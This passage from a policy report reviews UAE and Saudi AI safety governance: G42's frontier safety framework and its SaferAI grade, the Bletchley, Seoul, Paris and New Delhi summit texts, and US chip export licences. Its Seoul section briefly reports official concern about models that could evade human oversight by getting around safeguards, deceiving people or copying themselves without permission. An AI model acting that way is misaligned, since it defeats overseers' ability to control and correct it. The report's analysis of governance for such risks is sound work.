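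The article is partly evidence against the common reading and partly evidence for it. A security university in Riyadh published a discussion of extinction in 2023, so the idea was available to officials there. But El-Adawy complained that most of them saw superintelligence as distant and abstract and concentrated on everyday threats. He cited no survey, interviews or official papers, so this is one well-placed observer's judgement, and it is now more than three years old.

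### What officials have said and signed up to

SDAIA has since contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD supported, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia contributes to preparing first international report on AI safety* (2025). It also contributed to the 2026 report, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Both reports discuss biological weapons and loss of control at length, so SDAIA almost certainly knows about both risks. Saudi Gazette describes the kingdom's contribution to the first report as recommendations on digital governance and on balancing innovation with responsibility.

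At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, called for strong legal frameworks to reduce AI's risks, according to Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024). By September 2026 he was also saying that the aim was not to slow innovation. His call had by then led to guidance in Saudi Arabia, but no law.

Saudi Arabia's communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, has said that "instead of only following standards, we should help create them". The remark doesn't specify what the standards should prevent. Yousef Khalili, a technology executive who speaks for himself and not for the government, quotes it in his Arab News column *Superintelligent AI is coming and Saudi Arabia is ready*. Khalili thinks superintelligence could arrive in fewer than five years. He expects it to design cities and speed up medical research, but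 warns that without rules and alignment it could harm economies, displace jobs or deepen inequality. These harms are economic, even though his subject is superintelligence, and they would fit in the UAE's 2031 strategy.

*Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* (Cabral, 2025) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said "with such power comes responsibility" when launching the framework in February 2025. Xiao's statement did not mention a specific danger, but the framework lists two.

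### How G42's safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model reaches them. G42 released its framework nine months after promising one at Seoul. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the main rules of G42's framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

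G42 tests models for biological and cybersecurity capabilities. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design a new weapon with far greater potential for damage. It crosses the cybersecurity threshold if it could automate powerful attacks and cause critical damage. Both thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas the UAE and Saudi governments' ethics texts start from how an organisation uses it.

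G42 first tests its models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a G42 model scores lower than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. If the benchmarks are inconclusive, G42 runs deeper tests. To find dangerous abilities that refusals might hide, its engineers retrain the model, adjust their prompts and give the model software tools. They may also test a model in Arabic or Hindi if it was built for that language. This is sensible because a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language.

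The presumption saves a company behind the frontier a lot of work. It also makes G42 rely on the quality of someone else's evaluation, and on benchmarks that measure the relevant abilities. A model could do worse than a rival on a general biology test and still be better at the one laboratory step a terrorist needs help with.

G42 has two scales of safeguards, one against misuse of a released product and one against theft of the model. The table combines METR's extracts with the summary on G42's website.

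| Level | Against misuse | Against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special safeguards | No special safeguards; G42 may release the weights openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks; G42 monitors use and filters prompts | Criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to get the weights; G42 controls access and simulates attacks |
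| 3 | The model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse; G42 releases it in stages | Security resists concerted attempts with state support; G42 encrypts the weights and divides control over access |
| 4 | The model resists concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Security resists concerted attempts with state support |

G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. The second rule is stricter because filters and monitoring only work while G42 controls the model, and someone who steals the weights can remove them.

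G42's commitment is much firmer than any in the two governments' ethics texts or SDAIA's risk framework, because G42 has written down in advance a condition under which it must stop.

The upper half of the scale is less developed. For security, levels 3 and 4 have almost the same wording, so it is hard to say what level 4 adds. G42 has also promised to define a more advanced threshold that requires, for example, level 3, but only once a model has reached one of its existing thresholds.

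Loss of control is a larger gap. G42 has a plan for people who misuse its model, but no threshold for a model that works against the company. G42 said in its press release that its thresholds covered "autonomous decision-making risks", but its website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions. METR lists only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity for G42. Eight of the 12 frameworks that METR compared cover loss of control, advanced autonomy or the automation of AI research, but G42's and Meta's do not.

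A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. According to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, G42's chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, leads the board, and its other members are the heads of responsible AI and technology risk and the general counsel. The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible breaches and reports serious ones to the company's executive committee. That committee also approves changes to the framework, so the executives with the most to lose from a pause could rewrite the rule that requires it. For outside scrutiny, G42 has promised annual external audits and a yearly transparency report.

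### Third place, with help from the examiner

The French non-profit SaferAI has graded the safety frameworks of G42 and 11 other AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%).

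| Dimension | G42 | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 18% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating them | 24% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

G42's rank depends on its governance score. The four dimensions count equally, and without governance G42 would average about 20% and fall to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Its highest scores, all 90%, were for its governance board, its external audits, its channels for staff to report problems and the security standards it ties to each capability level. No other company scored above 25% for having a dedicated risk committee. G42 scored only 25% for internal audits, because they check whether staff follow the policy rather than whether the safeguards work. No company, including G42, scored above 10% for finding kinds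 of risk that nobody has yet listed.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. They also derived their criteria from an earlier proposal by SaferAI researchers. G42 therefore had advice from the group that later graded it, and a company in that position will tend to include what the grader looks for. This doesn't show that the marks are inflated, and SaferAI published its reasons for each mark so that others could check them, but G42's third place is not a fully independent result. METR also advised G42. It doesn't give marks, but it finds all nine of the elements it looks for in G42's framework, as it does in only five others.

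Both organisations assess what a company has written, so a high mark for the governance board means that G42 described the board well. It does not show whether the board has ever delayed a model.

### The Technology Innovation Institute and Humain

The Technology Innovation Institute made the same promise at Seoul as G42 but had not kept it by December 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework.

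The omission matters more for this institute than for most because it releases the weights of its Falcon models. A laboratory cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a company that sells access to a model can tighten its filters after a mistake. Under G42's rules, open release is an option at level 1, which covers models with minimal dangerous capabilities. The institute has published no equivalent limit, so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities would lead it to withhold a future Falcon model. The danger is smaller while Falcon models remain much less capable than the leading ones.

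Humain did not exist when the companies made their promises at Seoul, and it is not among the 12 publishers METR listed in December 2025. As a Saudi organisation, it falls within the scope of SDAIA's risk framework. That framework uses "Catastrophic" as a score on a grid and does not require a pause for any capability.

### From company policy to state policy

G42's framework, like most such frameworks, is voluntary, and G42 can change it. Some governments have begun to give these frameworks legal force. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues note, and EU rules let developers use theirs to show that they comply with the AI Act. The UAE's AI charter sets no penalty for developers that violate their frameworks.

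The order of events gives a rough test of whether these documents have influenced the two governments. In the UAE, G42 published its thresholds in February 2025. The national security policy for AI and the test laboratory in Abu Dhabi followed in 2026, but neither has a published check for whether AI models can help with biological weapons. G42 had already worked out a threshold and a testing procedure for this, and its chairman is the country's national security adviser, so the government could easily have drawn on that work.

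In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA published a study of AGI in 2025 and a risk framework in 2026. The framework covers general-purpose models, which may reflect what SDAIA's staff learned from the study, but it sets no threshold for dangerous abilities. Official drafting is slow, and SDAIA may have settled the framework's method before it finished the study, so a later version would better show whether the study influenced the framework. The 2050 goal is more likely to affect which research gets funded than to affect regulation.

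If one of G42's models crossed the biological threshold, four G42 officials and the executives above them would have the written duty to respond. The UAE's main AI policies do not require any ministry to intervene.

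## What the Gulf states signed and did at AI summits

Abroad, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have endorsed plainer warnings about advanced AI than either has written into its own policies. Governments have held four global AI summits since November 2023, and each ended with a non-binding political declaration. The table shows what each state signed, according to the official lists.

| Text | UAE | Saudi Arabia | What it covers on risk |
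|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | No | No | Cooperation on safety science, in an annex |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | AI that helps make chemical or biological weapons, or evades human oversight |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 (companies) | G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute | None of the first 16 companies | Severe risks, which each company must define |
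| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | Mainly access, jobs, energy and false information |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | "Potential security aspects" |

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain convened the first summit on frontier AI, where 28 countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, either because someone misused them on purpose or because they failed to follow human intent. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called bias, privacy and transparency critically important, so a government could sign without giving up its interest in ethics.

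The signatories agreed to study these risks together and to build national policies for them, including safety tests and expert staff in government. But they added that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" and that countries should consider the value of "pro-innovation" regulation, so a government could do very little and still keep to the agreement.

Newspapers in both countries reported the Bletchley Declaration's warning. *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* (Duncan, 2023), in Abu Dhabi's The National, mentioned "potential catastrophic harms". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023) mentioned "potentially catastrophic risks" to humanity.

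SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, spoke for the kingdom. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023) reports only one point about danger, which was the need for a shared understanding of frontier risks. The rest of the article covers education, a screening test for diabetic eye disease that is up to 92% accurate, and a programme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women. Arab News reports that on the second day he discussed international controls on AI with the Dutch digital minister.

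Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, attended for the UAE. Three weeks earlier, he had told a conference in Dubai that his biggest fear was governments taking too long to act, as Cabral (2023) reported in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*. He thought waiting 20 years would be too late, and his worries went beyond ethics and reputation to what would happen if military drones with AI went wrong.

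In the same speech he said, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible." He meant that governments can regulate only particular uses, because a self-driving car needs different rules from a language model. Those do need different rules, but governments could write them separately and include a set for the most capable models. The Bletchley Declaration traces the worst harms to what models can do, so by signing it the UAE endorsed an approach that its minister had just called unworkable.

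By the end of November he was warning about the opposite mistake, overregulation. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he compared strict AI rules to the resistance that kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years. The two warnings are compatible if he wanted early rules for dangerous uses and few rules for the technology itself, an approach Emirati policy has mostly followed.

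### Three texts at Seoul, 2024

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced three separate texts, which news reports often treat as one. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on 21 May and agreed to its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was among them.

A day later, both countries, along with 25 others and the EU, joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It contains the most specific description of severe AI risk that either government has endorsed. The ministers described dangerous models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and others that could escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying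 themselves without permission.

The ministers also agreed that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models developed there. They planned to work with companies to identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They neither promised to perform these roles nor set a deadline for the proposals, but this was still much closer to a plan than anything in the Bletchley text.

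Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024) covers safety testing, better public services, help for small firms, and AI's potential to address climate change and food security. It mentions "significant risks" but not weapons or loss of control.

The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was for companies. Sixteen AI developers signed it, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names both G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to explain which severe risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds it had set.

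Companies would take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". This gave Emirati officials a way to help decide when a model becomes too dangerous, though they had little need for it at the institute, since it is an Abu Dhabi government body.

Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, said that safety had to stay at the core of AI development, and in the same statement called the institute "committed to open source its large language models". These aims can conflict. The promised framework could have explained when safety would come first, but the institute, unlike G42, missed the deadline.

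### Paris, 2025

France called its summit the AI Action Summit and changed the focus of discussion. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) concentrates on wider access to AI, market concentration, jobs and energy use. On safety, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention catastrophic harm, weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. All the governments at Seoul share that last shortfall.

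The UAE signed the AI Action Summit (2025) statement, but Saudi Arabia is missing from both the French presidency's list of signatories and the one in the text on the Canadian prime minister's website. Five other countries on the Bletchley list are also missing: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye. Riyadh has given no known public explanation, but it was probably not objecting to strong language about AI disasters, because the statement contains none.

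In Paris, Alghamdi described the kingdom's record as a pioneering model for AI governance, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025). The UAE's most visible activity in Paris concerned infrastructure. Days before the summit, its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with President Macron. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed meets Emmanuel Macron in Paris to discuss AI collaboration* (2025) reports plans for "virtual data embassies" to support sovereign AI and cloud systems in both countries.

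A footnote limits the Paris statement to civilian AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Emirati policy is weaker than the summit texts on dangerous models but stronger on war. The 2022 ethics guidelines oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the 2024 foreign-policy position condemns AI that states build to destabilise other nations.

### New Delhi, 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, and described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. The list on the Indian foreign ministry's website (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has since grown to 92, and includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the United States, China, Iran and Israel.

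The declaration required little of governments, which is why so many could agree to it. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" says it is important to understand AI's "potential security aspects", and favours voluntary measures led by industry. As in Paris, the signatories left out weapons, loss of control and catastrophic harm. They welcomed a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. This could be useful, but no government has to contribute to it or test anything.

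### Summit promises and domestic policy

Neither government's main AI policies include the Bletchley warning or the two dangers from the Seoul ministers' statement. The UAE's AI Office left its earlier passages on deception and human override out of the July 2024 charter, two months after the UAE had endorsed a statement on those problems. The office may have wanted a short document, but one sentence would have been enough to keep the subject in.

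Saudi Arabia came somewhat closer with its 2026 risk framework, which mentions loss of human control and fits the Bletchley promise of "risk-based policies". The framework is weaker evidence of the summit's influence, because its categories probably came from the MIT repository and it has no threshold like those ministers discussed in Seoul.

The UAE can cite its new test laboratory in Abu Dhabi as a response to the Bletchley signatories' call for testing tools and public-sector expertise. But the laboratory's published tests cover neither of the two dangers that the government recognised in Seoul.

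The ministers' wording on managing risk in the Seoul statement covered the deployment and use of commercially available models in each country, so it would apply to an American model in an Abu Dhabi ministry. Both governments could argue that they had few frontier models of their own to regulate, but this excuses them only from the part on evaluating models developed at home.

The clearest result in the Gulf of any AI summit was G42's published rule for when it would pause development, which it had promised in Seoul. The companies there had promised a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could check who had delivered, but the Technology Innovation Institute's framework is still missing. Ministers from 27 governments had promised to collaborate on proposals, and it is difficult to say which of them failed to do so.

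### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also supported a scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both Gulf states have had nominees on its advisory panel since the first full edition. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA and Marwan Alserkal of the UAE's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. By July 2025 Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in Al Olama's office, had replaced Alserkal, while Albalawi remained, according to the member list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Albalawi is also a member of the OECD's expert group on AI risk, according to his OECD profile, *Fahad Ali Albalawi*.

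Alriyadh Daily overstated Saudi Arabia's role in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* when it described the country as taking part in "drafting" it. According to the report, the panel "provided technical feedback only" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and neither edition lists a writer from a Saudi or Emirati institution. G42 was an industry reviewer for both editions. The 2026 reviewers also include a "HumAIn", possibly the Saudi company.

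Panel members are supposed to share and promote the report's findings in their own countries. The 2025 edition has separate chapters on biological and chemical attacks and on loss of control, but Saudi Gazette listed its main risks as job losses, energy use, hacking and deepfakes. Although all four are in the report, the article left out the two subjects that Saudi ministers had endorsed in Seoul nine months earlier, and its list closely fits the common reading of Gulf documents.

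In its account of the next edition, Alriyadh Daily mentions research to keep AI systems under "effective human oversight" but again does not mention weapons. By then the evidence on weapons was more pressing. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

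The 2026 report also covered only risks at the frontier of AI, and no longer treated bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as separate topics. Bias and privacy take up much of the UAE's ethics guidelines and SDAIA's principles. An official who wanted to apply the report at home would therefore have found few places in either text where its findings fit.

### Safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their dangers. In November 2024, several of the countries that had signed the leaders' annex in Seoul formed an international network of these institutes. Neither Gulf state was a founding member, and there is no public sign that either has since joined or set up its own institute. Kenya was a founding member even though it had not signed the annex, so signing was not required to join.

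The UAE's test laboratory is the Gulf's nearest equivalent to a safety institute, but it certifies products and concentrates on security. In the Seoul ministers' statement, governments planned to share test methods and datasets through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". The laboratory could take part as one of those other institutions if the Cyber Security Council wanted it to study what dangerous models can do.

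### Forums in Riyadh, Dubai and the UN

None of the four summits took place in the Gulf, but both governments hold large conferences where they can choose the subject. SDAIA runs the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. The second, in 2022, drew more than 15,000 people, according to Sovereign Group's *Global AI Summit wraps up in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*. A senior official spoke about AI's exponential growth and potential benefits at the close.

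At the next edition, in September 2024, SDAIA and ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, launched the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. Under the charter, developers should respect Islamic values as well as the usual principles of AI ethics. It also covers a harm that the global summits hardly discuss, the loss of a society's values to technology built elsewhere. Adel El-Adawy, the scholar at the security university in Riyadh, had warned of both this loss and human extinction a year earlier, but the charter took up only the first.

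Dubai's annual World Governments Summit is mostly about how governments can use new technology. Larger dangers also come up, sometimes raised by foreign guests. In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called by video for an international AI watchdog modelled on the UN's nuclear agency.

UNESCO's influence on Saudi policy is easier to trace than that of the AI summits. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which Alghamdi discussed with a UNESCO official at Bletchley, opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It also reserves final decisions on irreversible and life-or-death matters for humans. SDAIA's 2023 principles contain close versions of both rules, which suggests that SDAIA can bring international language into its own documents. SDAIA finished those principles two months before Bletchley, so they don't show whether it would have also adopted international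 language on catastrophic risk. Its 2026 framework is better evidence on that question, and there SDAIA adopted the language only in part.

The UAE also belongs to the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, whose G7 code is closer to the Bletchley agenda than the other forums' texts are. Saudi officials have been active in the Global Partnership on AI, which the kingdom joined in 2026. SDAIA presented its "pioneering AI achievements" at one of the partnership's meetings in Paris, according to Ajel's *Saudi Arabia Affirms Commitment to Ethical and Responsible AI Development*.

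Both states also take part in the UN's work on AI. The National (2023) reported just before the Bletchley summit that Al Olama was a member of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Tuka Alhanai, the Emirati member of the UN's new scientific panel, is one of two members from the Arab region, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes her research as reliable machine learning for sensitive human decisions.

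The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) announced a delegation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Communications minister Abdullah Al-Swaha was to lead the delegation, which included Alghamdi.

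## Security conditions on US chip exports, 2023 to 2025

US export licences, unlike the summit declarations, carried possible penalties, including prison, for anyone who broke their terms. They were probably the strictest AI rules that Gulf buyers faced from 2023 to 2025.

### How an export licence works

Exporters need a licence from BIS to send items on its control list to certain countries. The list includes the most advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. Normally the exporter, not the buyer, applies for the licence and is responsible for its proper use, according to BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

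An American company that wants to send AI servers to a data centre in Abu Dhabi tells BIS what it is sending, what the servers are worth, who will use them and for what. BIS checks how reliable everyone involved is and reviews any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application. Before deciding, BIS may inspect the data centre or ask the Emirati government for an assurance about how the operator will use the servers. Officials have 90 days to settle the case or refer it to the president, not counting time spent on inspections, assurances and negotiating conditions.

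A US export licence generally lasts four years. It lists the items, quantities and approved users, and may also require reports, record-keeping or signed statements about use, according to National Law Review. The exporter must send the conditions in writing to everyone bound by them. A data centre operator in Abu Dhabi can therefore have duties under a licence it did not apply for.

BIS checks compliance on site, before or after delivery, and has an export control officer in Dubai, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*. A company that blocks a check may be added to BIS's Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence for items others can often buy without one. In a case described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$25000 penalty for export violations*, an Emirati company told BIS it would use American nickel powder to make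 seal rings for sale in the UAE. When officials visited after delivery, the company's director said it had meant to export the rings to a buyer in Azerbaijan. BIS fined the company $25,000.

A visit like this can show whether a server is still in its rack, but it is a poor way to find out who has used the server over the internet. BIS needs records of customers and their computing jobs for that, which may be one reason it attaches reporting duties to chip licences.

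A criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The maximum civil penalty in 2025 was $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so a $50 million shipment of AI servers could bring a penalty of up to $100 million. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice and ban an offender from all trade in controlled American goods. Losing access to chips would probably hurt a company that plans to buy them for years more than a fine would.

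If BIS stops requiring a licence for an item, buyers who already have it no longer need to follow the licence conditions they agreed to. This provision became important for the UAE in July 2026.

### What Washington was afraid of

American officials and lawmakers worried first about diversion, in which a buyer or middleman sends chips on to China. The UAE's large re-export trade, most of it through Dubai, makes it an obvious place for diversion.

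Chinese companies can also use chips they don't own by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Renting is harder to police than smuggling because only data crosses a border. In July 2023 the leaders of the House Select Committee on China, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the Commerce Department to address Chinese firms' use of cloud services in its next chip rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Urge Commerce to Tighten China Chip Controls* (2023).

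Anyone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model without paying for the chips and data used to train it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in May 2024 that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that promising methods were at least a year away. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carries the Reuters interview, reports that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault". The chips and weights would sit in a physically separate part of the data centre, with restricted access.

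Washington's final concern was G42 itself. In January 2024 Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleges that G42 had relationships with the telecoms company Huawei and the genetics company BGI, both under US restrictions. It also alleges that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported China's military. The committee's summary describes business links and the risk of theft, but no case of G42 passing American chips to China.

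In late 2023, G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers, and Xiao said, "We cannot work with both sides" (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). G42 also promised to remove Huawei hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. But a fund overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, took over those stakes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024).

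### The 2023 extension of chip controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to stop them from becoming routes to China. Mondaq lists the UAE and Saudi Arabia among them. Both were already on a BIS list of countries that raised concerns about the spread of missile technology, one of three lists it used to decide where the chip rule would apply. Countries that were also in Country Group A:5, the list of close partners, were exempt.

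The rule was less restrictive for Gulf buyers than this suggests. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for sales to most of the newly added countries, but a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS would therefore probably approve a sale to an Emirati bank and refuse one to a Chinese cloud company in Dubai.

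BIS said it did not want Chinese companies to set up data centres in other countries and train AI models there. This covered chips that Chinese companies owned, but a Chinese company renting computing time from G42 would have been a different case because G42 is headquartered in Abu Dhabi. To stop such rentals, BIS had to put conditions on the licences of G42 or its American partners.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

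In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) said that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern security. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies. Each gives assurances to its own government, and they consulted both governments closely. As of May 2024, the US and UAE governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology.

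Microsoft and G42 have not published their agreement. According to Microsoft, it requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, "responsible AI" and checks on customers. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models on it. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts. It could also seize G42's assets in many countries.

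Those are serious penalties, but Microsoft, which would impose them, is also G42's investor, supplier and business partner, and has a seat on its board. Microsoft would lose money and goodwill by punishing G42 for a small breach. It would have a much stronger reason to act on a large breach, since its own export licences could be at stake.

Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei. But Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing and doubted that the safeguards would stop Chinese espionage.

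BIS approved a licence for a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE that September, after delays over the risk that China might benefit. Axios learned some of its terms from people familiar with the deal, and they remain the best public evidence of what a Gulf chip licence contains:

- Microsoft must keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, people on the Entity List and people under Treasury sanctions.
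- For China, this covers the government, people physically in the country and staff of any organisation with headquarters there.
- Nobody may use the site to train models for people from embargoed countries.

By this account, a Chinese citizen who works for an American company in Abu Dhabi might still be allowed in, because the China-related restrictions depend on employer and location. The reported ban on use covers training but does not mention running an already trained model. A Chinese company could also want to rent chips for that purpose, for example to serve millions of users. The full licence may deal with both cases.

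### The data-centre programme and the Diffusion Rule

Applying for a separate licence for each sale is slow. At the end of September 2024, BIS extended its "validated end user" programme to data centres (BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). According to Nixon Peabody (2024), suppliers could ship approved items to a validated data centre without individual licences, as long as the items, name and address matched the data centre's entry on BIS's list. Data centres in countries under a US arms embargo could not join.

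In return, the operator was inspected much more closely at the start. It might have to give details of its customers and security measures, and its government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS said that the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would jointly judge each applicant. The programme suited a company with many shipments to one well-guarded site, but Microsoft and G42 still needed licences for their purchases in 2025.

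In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for US chip exports worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most others, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, had national limits. A Gulf buyer could get a larger allowance by qualifying as a "national" validated end user, while companies from the United States and its closest allies could qualify as "universal" validated end users. A notice to exporters, *New BIS License Types*, describes universal status as a single authorisation for data centres that own their computing capacity.

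The rule also introduced the first US export controls on model weights. They covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that few, if any, models had then reached. Reuters had noted in 2024 that no US regulation restricted the export of AI models.

Companies had until mid-May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, while President Donald Trump was in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have hurt American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The withdrawal freed both Gulf states from national limits but removed the only general rule on exporting model weights. Protecting weights in the Gulf again depended mainly on licence conditions and company agreements.

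### The May 2025 deals and the wait for licences

Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports that during Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, American officials set out a framework for sending hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the two countries. The UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Stargate UAE is to be its first gigawatt. The White House said the UAE had promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home.

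The licences took longer, and Smith said Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE before BIS approved new shipments in September. Microsoft announced the approval in November. The Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that Trump had said the best chips would stay in the United States.

The new licences allowed Microsoft to send Nvidia GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 of the older A100s. The A100 dates from 2020 and is much weaker, so the number of GB300s is far smaller. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, so the new chips would almost quadruple its computing power there. Microsoft described the safeguards as "updated and stringent" without saying what had changed since 2024.

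BIS also approved chips for UAE projects by the American company Oracle. But the approvals did not cover Emirati companies, and G42 was still waiting for approval in early November. At that stage, Washington would allow the chips in Abu Dhabi only if an American company controlled them.

### The approvals of 19 November 2025

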